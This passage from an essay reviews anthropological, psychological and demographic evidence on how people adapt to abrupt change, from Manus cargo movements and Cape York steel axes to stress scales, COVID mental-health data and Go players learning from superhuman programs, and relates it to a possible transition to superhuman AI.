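Manus had also been through an upheaval that is hard to reconcile with an easy transition. In February 1947, a few months after Paliau's return, a villager named Wapei announced that Jesus had spoken to him in a dream. He said the dead would come back the following Sunday with everything the white people had, and nobody would work, fall ill or die again. To prepare, people were to think only good thoughts, stop fishing and gardening, and destroy their possessions. Some of these seagoing people even destroyed their canoes. Many began to shake violently, and the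 episode became known as the Noise, from a local word for shaking.

Sunday passed without the prophecy coming true, so Wapei named the next Sunday. When that failed too, one of his brothers cut off his head, as Wapei had asked them to do if he proved wrong. The prophecy had already reached other villages, where people saw omens and waited too. The episode lasted less than three months and left people hungry and exhausted.

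Mead treated the Noise as an anomaly. Schwartz took down detailed accounts from people who had lived through it and concluded that such hopes were present throughout the movement. After Mead left, he and Shargo discovered that a second movement had been going on around them. Since December 1952, people in several villages had been collecting their ancestors' bones for new cemeteries, because a message from the dead promised that a transformed world would follow. They kept this secret from Mead. According to Smith's *Cargo cults chance and conspiracy*, people also avoided talking to Mead about the Noise, and she did not press them. In *Confronting the Margaret Mead Legacy* (Foerstel and Gilliam 1994), the sociologist Peter Worsley calls Mead's study inadequate and praises Schwartz's.

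The Noise was probably also an inference, although it looks like a textbook case of overload. Manus people had always believed that prosperity depended on the dead, and they had seen enormous wealth arrive by ship and plane but had never seen a factory. Schwartz found that neither poverty nor personality explained who joined the later cemetery movement. People mostly followed existing social divisions. If they had simply been breaking down under too much change, we would expect the most heavily affected or the most fragile to have joined first.

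The reforms did not collapse either. Paliau openly condemned the cemetery movement at a meeting in May 1954. Many of its followers defied him, so he called everyone back the next night and argued until nearly dawn, when all those present agreed to end it. Ten years later he won election to the territory's first House of Assembly, and he went on to serve a second term. Manus society seems to have kept functioning through an abrupt change while many of its members went through episodes of frantic expectation. Manus is also the clearest case here of a sense of rupture, since people had named their new way of life and could say when it began. It is poor evidence of calm, because a trained observer lived in the village for half a year and missed what her neighbours were doing at the graves.

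### Steel axes on Cape York

In 1952 the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp published "Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians", which became the standard example of a single tool breaking down a society. He had spent 29 months between 1933 and 1935 among the Yir Yoront and their neighbours on the west coast of Cape York, in northern Australia. *Of acts and axes* (Taylor, 1984) sets out the argument in stages.

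Stone for axe heads came from quarries some 650 kilometres to the south. Trading partners passed it north from one to the next in exchange for spears tipped with stingray barbs, often at large ceremonies. Older men held these partnerships, so they made and owned the axes. Women used axes for essential tasks but had to borrow them from a husband or another male relative. Young men and children had to borrow them too, and each loan reminded both the borrower and the owner of their relative rank. The axe also belonged to one clan, Sunlit Cloud Iguana, through a myth about its origin.

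Missionaries then began handing out steel axes as wages, as festival presents and as gifts to anyone they thought deserving. The Yir Yoront had no technical difficulty with the new tool. But a young man or a woman could now own one, while the older men, who mistrusted the missionaries, often went without and had to borrow from their juniors and their wives. The stone trade lost its purpose, which removed one reason for attending the ceremonies. Controlling the supply of axes made the missionaries bosses of a kind the Yir Yoront had never known, with power over everybody at once. No myth accounted for the steel axe, either. It could belong to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan because it was an axe, or to the Ghost clan, which already had the white people's things.

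Sharp predicted that myth-making would fail to keep up with such novelties and that the whole system of belief would collapse. For the older men, this accurately described a world in which the rules no longer held. But the axes gave women and young men in the same camps a new sense of freedom, so the Yir Yoront did not all experience the change in the same way.

The anthropologist Allan Holmberg gave axes to the Siriono of eastern Bolivia and watched what happened. According to Métraux, a man who had been able to cut one palm heart a day could now cut half a dozen, and the camp feasted that evening. Honey also became plentiful, which led to more mead and more drunken quarrels, mostly between people who had received an axe and people who had not. Within a year the axe owners had gardens and surplus food to trade. By contrast, the Tupari of western Brazil said that jealousy over food disappeared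 once everyone could feed himself. However, many of them died of diseases they caught while tapping rubber to earn their axes.

In both places the tool did what people wanted. How they fared afterwards depended a good deal on how many people had one.

### The collapse that did not come

John Taylor, an Australian anthropologist, went to find out what had happened to the people Sharp had described, many of whom had settled at the Edward River mission. When he arrived in 1968, children and adults could recite their clans' totems without hesitation, even though church records showed hundreds of baptisms and seemed to confirm that a new religion had replaced the old one. Taylor reports in *Goods and Gods* that the men still owned the axes and the women had to borrow them.

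People had explained the newcomers partly by extending old myths. In one, two brothers set fire to a great hut full of sleeping people after their neighbours insulted them. A version Taylor recorded adds that those who jumped out first were unburnt and became white people, while the more badly burnt became the other peoples of the region. People did not need to know a myth for everything. If they had no story for the feral pig, they assumed that somebody else had one, probably a white man.

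According to Taylor, Sharp's mistake was to see the belief system as a complete catalogue of the world. Sharp had listed more than 220 totems for one clan of about forty people. If the other 25 clans had as many, the total would be around 5,000, and such a tightly fitted system might well break when something new arrived. Taylor couldn't find lists anywhere near that long. He thinks the totems are labels for events in myth that justify each clan's claim to its land, and that such a system can leave out many things without breaking.

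In 1971 one of Taylor's closest informants, Eddie, flew to Brisbane to visit him. It was his first time on a jet and in a large city. He asked whether the tall buildings came from "story", meaning from mythical events. Taylor said that people had made them, and drove him past one under construction. Then they crossed a huge steel bridge, and Eddie asked what it was called. It was the Story Bridge, named after a public official. Eddie decided that it must have grown out of the ground like a mangrove, and the rest of Brisbane did not puzzle him.

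He was no longer confused, but he had misunderstood the city. If someone had asked him in a survey that evening whether he understood it, he could honestly have said yes. A test for loss of understanding therefore has to check what people believe, because a satisfying but mistaken explanation can make them feel that they understand.

The beliefs had survived, but by 1988 Taylor found heavy drinking, violence that fairly often ended in killing, and neglect of children and old people. Residents said they did not yet have the story for alcohol. The Queensland government had planned to turn the settlement into an ordinary self-governing town, but the residents had not gained control of it. Taylor concludes that they adapted in a way that kept their values and left a permanent place for outside managers. Their world view survived better than Sharp had feared, though they lost more of their independence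 than he had emphasised.

### Who chose, and who held the supply

Manus may have done well partly because its people chose their change, while missionaries imposed change on the Yir Yoront. Paliau's followers debated the New Way and gave up the marriage exchanges together, with a leader of their own. On Cape York, wives came to own axes through one gift after another, without anyone deciding that they should.

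But the two cases are more similar than they appear in people's access to manufactured goods. Manus people chose how to live but did not control the supply of these goods, and both the Noise and the cemetery movement were attempts to obtain them by other means. The people of Edward River repeatedly asked for a mission. Taylor interprets the anxieties Sharp saw there in the 1930s as a short disturbance over how to secure European goods, and the invitation to the Anglicans as the local solution.

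People on both sides of such exchanges understood the value of controlling supply. Métraux writes that Jesuits in the upper Amazon set up forges to attract and hold converts, and that one of them advised his colleagues to be sparing with iron. The Conibo of the Ucayali river threatened to kill a missionary if he kept giving tools to others, because they wanted a monopoly. For the nurse, this suggests that whether she had a say in the new systems and whether someone could withdraw them may matter as much as how fast they arrived. The comparison rests on two small places that also differed in many other ways, including how many goods their people had seen and how they were governed.

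### Did factories and cities make people ill?

Case studies can't settle whether change itself makes people ill. Toffler's theory implies that a man who leaves his village for a factory should sleep worse and have more headaches than a similar man who stayed. The sociologists Alex Inkeles and David Smith had gathered evidence that could test this before Toffler's book appeared. For *Becoming Modern* (1974), their teams interviewed almost 6,000 men aged 18 to 32 in Argentina, Chile, India, Israel, Nigeria and East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The men included farmers, recent migrants from the countryside, factory workers with different lengths of service, and city workers outside industry.

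One set of questions measured "modernity", which included openness to new experience, a habit of planning and the belief that people can influence their own lives. Another covered psychosomatic symptoms that often accompany mental strain, such as trouble sleeping, headaches or a pounding heart. The researchers then compared otherwise similar men who had spent different amounts of time in schools, factories or cities.

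Schooling and factory work raised the modernity scores in every country, but neither factory work nor city life consistently raised the number of symptoms. This is some of the best evidence against the general form of future shock, because it covers six very different countries and tests a clear prediction.

The study left out women and older people, and it may have missed men who broke down in the city and went home before anyone interviewed them. The factory workers also had wages and were following a path that others had taken, so a cousin could tell a new arrival what the foreman was like and what a room cost. Moving to the city changed nearly everything in such a man's life but did not take away his foresight. The higher planning scores show that factory workers thought ahead more, though nobody checked whether their plans worked out.

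### Russian deaths in the early 1990s

Some populations have fared far worse. Between 1990 and 1994, life expectancy at birth in Russia fell from 63.8 to 57.7 years for males and from 74.4 to 71.2 for females. Francis Notzon and colleagues, who published these figures in 1998, found that deaths between the ages of 25 and 64 made up about three quarters of the decline. Heart disease, strokes and injuries accounted for roughly two thirds of the decline. In those years the Soviet state disappeared, prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 alone, and many jobs and savings became nearly worthless. The decline shows what failure to adapt can look like in a country with universal schooling and many doctors, although no new technology caused it.

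Researchers still dispute why life expectancy fell. Peder Walberg and colleagues (1998) found that it fell furthest in regions with high labour turnover, a measure that counts people starting jobs as well as people leaving them. This would be expected if the amount of change itself caused the decline, but these regions also had large rises in crime, and the study could not separate the effects of the two. In 2009 David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee blamed rapid mass privatisation, which they linked to a rise of about 13 percent in deaths among working-age men across post-communist countries. Other economists reanalysed the data and found no reliable link.

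Alcohol is the strongest rival explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking had cut deaths sharply after 1985, and some of the deaths after it ended were probably ones it had delayed by a few years. Jay Bhattacharya and colleagues (2013) estimated that the end of the campaign explained a large share of the mortality crisis. Despair may also have led people to drink, so alcohol and stress aren't strictly alternatives. But Poland and the Czech Republic rebuilt their economies just as abruptly without a comparable rise in deaths, so speed alone is unlikely to explain the crisis. If overload did cause the deaths in Russia, it can kill a great many people without their society disappearing.

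### What the newcomers had in common with everyone else

The strangers these communities met had better tools and more people behind them, but they were humans, not superior minds. Highlanders who inspected a prospector's latrine could tell he was human because he had the same kind of body as they did. Someone in the 2030s who looked as closely at a superhuman system would presumably find it even less like her than she had first thought.

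People in these communities could also join the newcomers, because the newcomers were human. Paliau sat in a legislature with white Australians and argued with them eighteen years after he launched the New Way. Highland children learned English and became teachers and members of parliament. But no amount of schooling would bring an unaltered person level with a mind that far exceeds the best human ones, though augmentation might, if it works.

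After the first jump, the technology also changed little in the ways that mattered locally. A steel axe of 1955 was hardly better than one of 1935, so people had time to build new habits around it, and they soon forgot how recent it was. Métraux notes that many South American Indians came to deny that anyone could fell a tree with stone, and called their ancestors' tools thunder stones. In the Wahgi valley, elders still knew how to make stone axes in 1981, when they taught the anthropologist John Burton. The Pitt Rivers Museum has a copy he made, along with an original that Leahy collected in the valley before 1937.

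When technology advances in a single jump, a community may be bewildered at first but can study the new technology until it understands it. The Piro of the Ucayali killed their missionary, Father Ricketer, only once they were certain they could work his forge without him. They were able to learn how because the forge did not change in the meantime.

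## Experiments and long-term studies of how people adapt to change

The people of Manus and Cape York got new tools, new rulers and new neighbours at once, so nobody can tell which of these did the harm. Psychologists have mostly studied smaller changes, one at a time, in people they could question before and after. Their measurements mainly concern overload, and are less directly relevant to foresight and the sense of rupture. These studies can hardly test for loss of understanding, because nearly all the participants knew what a divorce or a dismissal was.

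### Points for every change

Toffler's main evidence that change itself makes people ill came from a questionnaire. In 1967 the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published the Social Readjustment Rating Scale, a list of 43 events that includes the death of a spouse, a traffic ticket and Christmas. Wallace, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *The social readjustment rating scale*, explain how it works. Holmes and Rahe asked 394 people to rate how much readjustment each event requires, whether or not it is welcome, with marriage set at 500. They averaged the answers and divided by ten, which put marriage at 50 and the death of a spouse at 100. A person's score is the total for the listed events she experienced in a given period, usually a year. Rahe found that people with about 150 points tended to stay healthy over the next year, while those who fell ill typically had more than 300.

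The nurse could have a turbulent year and still score low. If she moved to a different line of work (36 points), went back to school (26) and had new responsibilities (29) and hours (20), her total would be 111. Being fired as well would add 47 and take her just past 150. The list has no item for changes in the wider world, so a new technology counts only once it affects her job, home or family.

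The scores predict illness weakly. In 1970 Rahe and two colleagues reported on nearly 2,700 sailors who had filled in a version of the list before going to sea. Their scores had a correlation of 0.118 with their later illnesses, so life changes accounted for about 1.4 percent of the variation in illness. A review cited by Wallace and colleagues put the share at no more than 9 percent. Yet the scale is often presented with much more alarming odds. *How Stress Is Related to Age, Education, Physical Activity, Body Mass Index*, for example, gives a 37 percent chance of falling ill within two years at 150 to 199 points and 79 percent above 300. The correlation among the sailors seems too weak to support odds like these.

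Even the weak link may be partly circular, since the list includes "change in sleeping habits", and someone may be sleeping badly because she is already ill. Toffler's claim that welcome changes are also a strain has some support. In a study of people in Florida that Wallace and colleagues summarise, the full list predicted symptoms of stress better than the undesirable events alone. But a longer list is more likely to include something relevant, and other researchers found that unwelcome events had a stronger effect. Events of the past year also predicted symptoms better than older ones, so the strain seems to wear off.

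Small irritations may matter more than any of the 43 events on the Holmes and Rahe scale. According to Simply Psychology's *Social Readjustment Rating Scale (SRRS)*, a list of daily hassles tended to predict anxiety and depression better than the scale did. If so, hospital software that changed every few weeks would harm the nurse's health more than news of a breakthrough would.

### What people expect to feel

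Anyone who imagines how it would feel to live through a singularity is predicting their own feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasting. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) notes that people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad but are much worse at predicting how long the feeling will last. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) attributes part of the error to the "psychological immune system", the excuses and second thoughts people use to talk themselves out of distress. These work best when people don't notice them, so people leave them out of their forecasts.

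In one experiment, women at the University of Texas applied for a $25 job by reading answers to 15 questions into a microphone. Half believed that one business student would decide alone, using questions of doubtful relevance. The other half believed that three students would judge their answers to well-explained questions and would reject an applicant only if all three independently agreed. Thirty-nine of the women first predicted, on a ten-point scale, how a rejection would affect their happiness. The experimenters then rejected everybody.

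The women in both groups had expected their happiness to fall by about two points and to be nearly as low ten minutes later. It actually fell by 0.40 points after the unfair decision and by 0.68 after the fair one. Ten minutes later, the women who had received the unfair decision were back at their starting level, on average, while those who had received the fair one were 1.26 points below theirs.

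For someone facing superhuman AI, the difference between the two groups may be more relevant than the overall error. A lone judge who asks silly questions is easy to dismiss. If a system that assessed people better than any manager turned the nurse down for a job, she would have fewer excuses, and the rejection might hurt for longer. This is only an inference from 39 students who lost the chance of a small payment.

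Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that the usual method made people look worse at forecasting than they are. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" afterwards, then later ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Before the 2008 American presidential election, Levine and colleagues had students predict their happiness if Barack Obama won. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3 on a nine-point scale. Those later asked about their happiness in general were much happier than that, but those asked how happy they felt about the result gave answers that matched the predictions. In a separate study, at least three quarters of the people who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

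Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine's group had also pooled earlier research badly, leaving out many studies that contradicted its view and misclassifying others. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues defended their pooling and added an experiment with a news story about a child's death. People who had read only a summary rated how bad they expected the full story to make them feel at 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Those who read the full story reported 4.3 immediately afterwards, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Another group, who watched a neutral video for two minutes before answering, reported only 2.9. Levine's group accepts that people often fail to foresee how quickly they will adapt, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how well people predict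 what they will feel while the event is on their minds.

On this evidence, someone who dreads the 2030s may well be right about how she will feel when she thinks about what has happened, but she probably overestimates how much of the day she will spend thinking about it. In a diary study cited by Levine and colleagues, people's everyday feelings were much the same a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a few months before, yet they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when researchers asked them about the attacks. So she could feel a strong sense of rupture and still have an ordinary week. Opinion polls can also get very different answers depending on whether they ask people how they feel about AI or how they feel in general.

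However, Gilbert and colleagues also note that forecasts go wrong when an event differs from what people pictured. Students have a fair idea of what losing an election is like, but nobody has a comparable idea of superintelligence. There is therefore no good reason to assume that people who imagine it will overestimate its effect, as they usually do with other events.

### Recovery, and where it stops

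Many psychologists used to believe that each person has a set point of happiness and returns to it after almost any event. Annual surveys of the same people have since shown that this is too simple. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* traces this change of view to studies published in the 2000s.

*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, by Clark, Diener and colleagues, used twenty rounds of a German survey. The results were consistent with complete recovery from divorce, widowhood and layoffs, and the extra satisfaction from marriage or a new child also wore off. But unemployed men showed little sign of getting used to unemployment. Duration probably matters here, since a layoff is over in a day and unemployment continues. Recovery can also be slow. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* puts it at about seven years after the death of a spouse,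 which would be most of the nurse's ten-year transition.

In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for 15 years. Those who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with life and then partly recovered, but on average they didn't return to their old level even after they found work again. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to losing work again.

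*Subjective Well-Being and Adaptation to Life Events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2011) pooled 188 publications covering nearly 66,000 people and eight events in family and working life. Most events affected people's satisfaction with their lives more strongly and more consistently than their day-to-day moods, and how desirable an event appeared poorly predicted its effects. The finding about desirability fits Toffler's argument, but the events also differed greatly in how much they hurt and for how long, so any single total of "change" is a crude measure.

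Unemployment does so much damage partly because of what it means to be without a job. Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployment hurt people in Britain less when more of those around them were also out of work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they reached retirement, although they had no more to do than before. A society in which AI did most of the work might therefore be easier to live in than one in which it had taken a tenth of workers' jobs. The transition could be the worst period, especially for the first people to lose their jobs.

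### How quickly normal moves

Altman's claim that wonders become routine depends on a shifting baseline. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) measured how fast one such baseline, people's sense of normal weather, shifts. They used more than two billion Twitter posts sent from the United States between 2014 and 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of posts about the weather with how far the temperature departed from what was usual for that place and season. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual, but they stopped remarking on the same temperatures when these came back year after year. The researchers estimated that people judged temperatures against those of roughly two to eight years earlier.

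Moore and colleagues combined climate projections with their estimate of how quickly people's sense of normal temperatures shifts. They found that temperatures would not clearly stand out from people's recent experience at any point in this century. A person whose sense of normal shifts this quickly could live through a very large change without feeling a sudden break.

But the researchers also measured the mood of the posts and found that people had not become comfortable. Extreme temperatures still made the mood worse, even where people no longer mentioned them. This supports Mowshowitz's doubt that people who no longer remark on AI have got used to it.

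The weather also changes far more slowly than AI. If people judge the present against conditions five years ago, a climate that warms by 0.02 degrees a year always seems 0.1 degrees warmer than normal, which is too little to notice. A capability that doubles every seven months is always about 380 times what it was five years before. People's baseline for AI would move too, but it would lag so far behind that the present could keep looking strange, depending on how much of that growth they encounter in their own lives.

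The way a change is presented also affects how large it seems. Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people one of two graphs of the same warming trend in a town. One showed the average winter temperature each year, and the other showed only whether the lake had frozen. People who saw the lake graph judged the effect of climate change to be greater, by about 0.4 standard deviations across experiments with 799 participants. Follow-up work suggested that the yes-or-no data made them see a sudden shift where the trend was gradual.

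Much of what people hear about AI is binary, like the lake data. A model either passes the nursing exam or fails it, and a hospital either uses it for admissions or doesn't. Someone who learned of steady progress only through such reports might remember a year when everything changed. The experiments used graphs, though, and people who walk past the lake every winter might react differently.

### Steady growth, sudden surprise

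People also underestimate exponential growth while they are watching it. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue short, exponentially growing series of numbers without calculating. In one, an index of pollution went from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should be about 22,000. In tests like this, it was not unusual for two thirds of people to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Explaining exponential growth didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow. Wagenaar and Han Timmers later reported that giving people more data points didn't help either, which suggests that insiders may not do better by paying close attention.

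This bias could make a perfectly regular process feel like a break. As an illustration made for this question, suppose that the ability of some software doubles every year and that it will be able to replace a clerk when it reaches 512. Every year the clerk assumes that it will go on gaining as much as it gained in the past year. When it reaches 16, it has just gained 8, so she expects to be safe for (512 − 16)/8 = 62 years. She actually has five. If she repeats the estimate each year, she gets these answers:

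| Years actually left | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years she expects to have | 62 | 30 | 14 | 6 | 2 |

In four years, the clerk goes from thinking her job is safe for life to expecting it to last two more years, and then it is gone in one. She would reasonably tell people that progress had suddenly gone out of control, though the software was still doubling every year. Real people don't extrapolate this rigidly, and Wagenaar and Sagaria's subjects partly allowed for the acceleration. But even a milder version of the error would make the number of years she expects to keep her job fall by much more than one each year.

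People showed the same bias outside the laboratory in the early months of COVID-19. Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020) found in late March 2020 that Americans thought infections were growing in a straight line. Unlike in 1975, a short instruction to avoid the mistake raised people's estimates, along with their support for social distancing. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2020) found that people made smaller errors when the researchers described an epidemic by its doubling time instead of its daily growth rate. So the clerk might foresee more if someone told her the doubling time. That would help only while the doubling time stayed the same, and METR's estimates of it for AI have changed.

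### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 is probably the best-measured case of sudden change in everyday life. Within a few weeks in the spring of 2020, governments closed schools and told billions of people to stay at home. Eric Robinson and colleagues (2022) pooled 65 studies that had measured the same people's mental health before the pandemic and again during 2020. Mental health symptoms rose in March and April by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of the pre-pandemic distribution to about the 54th. By May to July, the average increase was smaller, and the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. Symptoms of depression rose more than the others, and people with physical illnesses fared worse.

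A larger review by Ying Sun and colleagues (2023) found no overall change in general mental health or anxiety and a minimal worsening of depression, with women somewhat worse off than men. If speed of change alone overloaded people, these effects should have been much larger. However, these are averages, which can stay nearly level even if some people break down, because others may be happier working from home.

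In April 2020, early in the COVID pandemic, hardly anyone could say whether schools would open in September or whether a wedding could go ahead. Many people still divide their recent lives into the years before COVID and the years since. The pandemic caused widespread loss of foresight and a widespread sense of rupture, but only mild overload on average. So it is risky to infer from good scores on a mental-health questionnaire that people are not experiencing a singularity.

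Ruth Ogden (2020) asked 604 people in Britain during the first lockdown how quickly time was passing. More than 80 percent said that its speed had changed, and they split about evenly between faster and slower. The days felt slowest to people who were older, more stressed, less busy or less satisfied with their social contacts. The lockdown was one of the most abrupt changes in British daily life since the war, yet it felt slow to many of the people living through it. How fast a transition to superhuman intelligence feels might likewise depend more on how busy people are than on the machines themselves.

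Several features made the pandemic easier to bear than a transition might be. Many governments replaced lost wages. Nearly everyone expected the pandemic to end, and most people meant to resume their familiar lives afterward. People also understood roughly what a virus was and what they could do about it.

### One change after another

The Canadian social psychologist Roxane de la Sablonnière argued in 2017 that psychologists had studied individual events at length and neglected changes to whole societies. She reserved the term "dramatic social change" for change that is rapid, breaks the social structure, breaks the norms for how people behave, and threatens their cultural identity. The collapse of the Soviet Union is a typical case. A slow change can transform a society just as deeply, but she classed it as incremental. The pandemic was rapid enough to meet her first criterion, but in most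 countries the institutions and much of the old way of life survived it. A soft takeoff could be either dramatic or incremental in her terms, depending on whether institutions held while people adjusted.

Her typology identifies conditions but doesn't predict how much distress each causes. It helps explain why someone can cope with a divorce but struggle when a whole society changes. After a divorce, people can rely on friends, courts and customs that haven't changed. If those are changing too, people have less to rebuild their lives with.

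Most of the research so far also looks at one change followed by a stable period. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* notes that most evidence for adaptation comes from single events, and *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* makes a similar criticism of research on major life events. If a superhuman intelligence kept improving, people would not have such a stable period.

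A simple model, again only an illustration, shows why this matters. Suppose that each change costs a person one unit of well-being and that she recovers half of whatever she has lost every year. If changes keep coming at intervals of T years, her loss just after each one settles at

1/(1 − 2^(−T)).

With a change every two years, the load is 1.3 units, slightly more than that of a single change. With one a year it is 2, with one a quarter it is 6.3, and with one a month it is about 18. She recovers from each change equally fast in all four cases. A psychologist who studied only one of the changes would find healthy adaptation and might conclude that the others would do her no harm. If her recovery sped up along with the changes, the load would stay constant, as in the change-of-clock result.

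The model assumes that each new change hurts as much as the last, but the few studies of repeated events have had mixed results. *Does it Really Feel the Same?* (Luhmann and Eid, 2009) found that Germans became less satisfied with life with each new spell of unemployment, but were more satisfied at a second divorce than at the first. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* describes research in which people who had been through one to nine bad events in their lives had better well-being than people who had been through none or through ten or more. Some practice with change seems to help, but this probably depends on the kind of change. Retraining for a fifth time might be much easier for someone who had done it successfully four times before than for someone whose last four skills had each become worthless within a year.

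## Whether human ability rises along with the technology

Besides getting practice at change, people might become more capable in general while the technology improves. They would then absorb each change more easily than their parents would have.

People would feel less future shock if the number of new things they could learn or decide about each year grew about as fast as the number they had to. The number they have to deal with may grow more slowly than AI capability, because most advances never reach any one workplace, such as a nurse's ward. Near the end of a hyperbolic curve, though, to keep up, a person would have to think faster in inverse proportion to the time left.

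Schooling, tools and augmentation could each raise A. Tools can also lower D by doing some of the learning and deciding for her. She would then be less busy, but she would understand no more of what is going on.

### Better-educated minds

Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people from 1909 to 2013, and found an average rise of 2.8 IQ points a decade. Scores rose by 4.1 points a decade on reasoning tasks that need almost no prior knowledge, such as continuing a series of numbers, and by 2.1 on tests of vocabulary and general knowledge.

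In *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), Flynn argued that IQ scores had risen because a habit of abstract thought had spread, not because people had become as much cleverer as the scores implied. Taken literally, the gains would give the average person of 1909 a score of about 71 by the standards of 2013, close to the usual cut-off for intellectual disability. A child asked in 1900 what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern child gives the more abstract answer that earns the mark, which is that both are mammals.

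Flynn also drew on interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria conducted with peasants in Central Asia around 1931. Luria told them that there were no camels in Germany and that a certain city was in Germany, then asked whether the city had camels. Some said they couldn't know because they had never seen it. A person who won't reason from a premise she can't check will struggle to follow an explanation of anything outside her experience. So if Flynn was right, the twentieth-century gains probably helped people understand new technology.

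The gains have since slowed or reversed in several rich countries. Pietschnig and Voracek found almost no rise on knowledge tests after 1987. The most informative data come from Norway, where nearly all young men took ability tests for military service. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg analyzed the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991 and found that the average rose up to the 1975 birth year and then fell.

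Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the same rise and fall in Norwegian men's IQ scores among brothers as between families, after allowing for birth order and for weaker candidates whose scores were missing. This is evidence against the theory that scores fell because less able parents had more children. That would lower the average of later families, but it wouldn't make younger brothers score worse than older ones, because parents don't pass on worse genes to their later children. Something in the men's surroundings must therefore have changed, though Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, says the cause can't be determined from the study.

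Newer research makes it less certain that ability really fell. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites Norwegian work that attributes lower arithmetic and vocabulary scores partly to digital calculation tools and outdated word lists. In Austria, Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, found that scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different abilities weakened. This could mean that people are specialising more. Specialists may do very well in their own field but might find it harder to change fields. An average can also hide large losses in formal reasoning alongside gains at the more concrete level below it, a pattern that the economics blog Conversable Economist (2019) describes.

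School test results have recently been falling too. PISA is an international test of how well 15-year-olds can apply what they have learned. Average reading scores in the mostly rich countries of the OECD fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, which the OECD (2026) equates to about one and a half years of learning. Reading scores had peaked around 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have started the decline. The OECD was most surprised that scores fell most among pupils from wealthy families. The decline isn't inevitable, since Britain improved in all three PISA subjects (Hannon, *AI Use Contributes to Global Decline in Student Reading Skills, OECD Says*).

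Comparing a rise of three IQ points a decade with AI capabilities that double every few months doesn't show that people can no longer keep up, because the units don't match. An IQ score places a person relative to a reference group with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The scale has no true zero, so doubling an IQ means nothing. If everyone became twice as capable overnight, test publishers would update the reference group and the average would be 100 again. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks, which does have a zero, but nobody knows how many IQ points one doubling is worth.

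Each gain can still be described on its own scale. If average IQ rose 2.8 points over a decade, the average person would score at about the 57th percentile of the earlier population. If the length of tasks AI can do kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 145,000-fold over the same period.

The Flynn effect is also mostly a difference between people born at different times. The nurse wouldn't gain three points by living through the 2030s, though the students who came after her might. She could go back to school. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated from studies of some 600,000 people that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. But each gain would take her a year, and an IQ test doesn't measure how well she adapts to change, which is the other half of the claim.

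### Learning from a stronger player

Go players have had superhuman machines to learn from for about ten years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a later superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move.

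Professional Go players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that did not appear in earlier recorded games, and these novel moves became more closely linked with good play. This suggests that players did more than copy the programs, though copying probably accounts for part of the improvement. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied nearly 750,000 professional moves and found that players improved most in the early part of the game, which they can prepare at home with a program. Younger players improved more than older ones.

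So people can learn from a superhuman system within a few years, but Go players did not keep pace with the machines. In October 2017, DeepMind reported that its new program, AlphaGo Zero, had won 100 games to none against the version that defeated Lee. One exception came in 2023, when a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a top Go program in 14 out of 15 games. He had needed another program to find the weakness he exploited, though he could exploit it without further help once he had learned how.

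Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people a machine's knowledge directly. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess only by playing against itself, and looked inside it for patterns that guided its moves. They kept patterns that were unusual in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these patterns and studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on the new positions they were given afterward.

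The study had only four grandmasters and no comparison group, so practice alone might explain some of the improvement. The grandmasters also had to work out the ideas from AlphaZero's moves, because it could not explain them in words. They managed this after spending most of their lives on chess, but the nurse has no comparable preparation for learning from a superhuman system that runs a hospital.

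### Skills that fade with use

Go professionals study with programs because they have to compete without them. Most other people use AI to get a job done, and this can leave them less able to do it alone.

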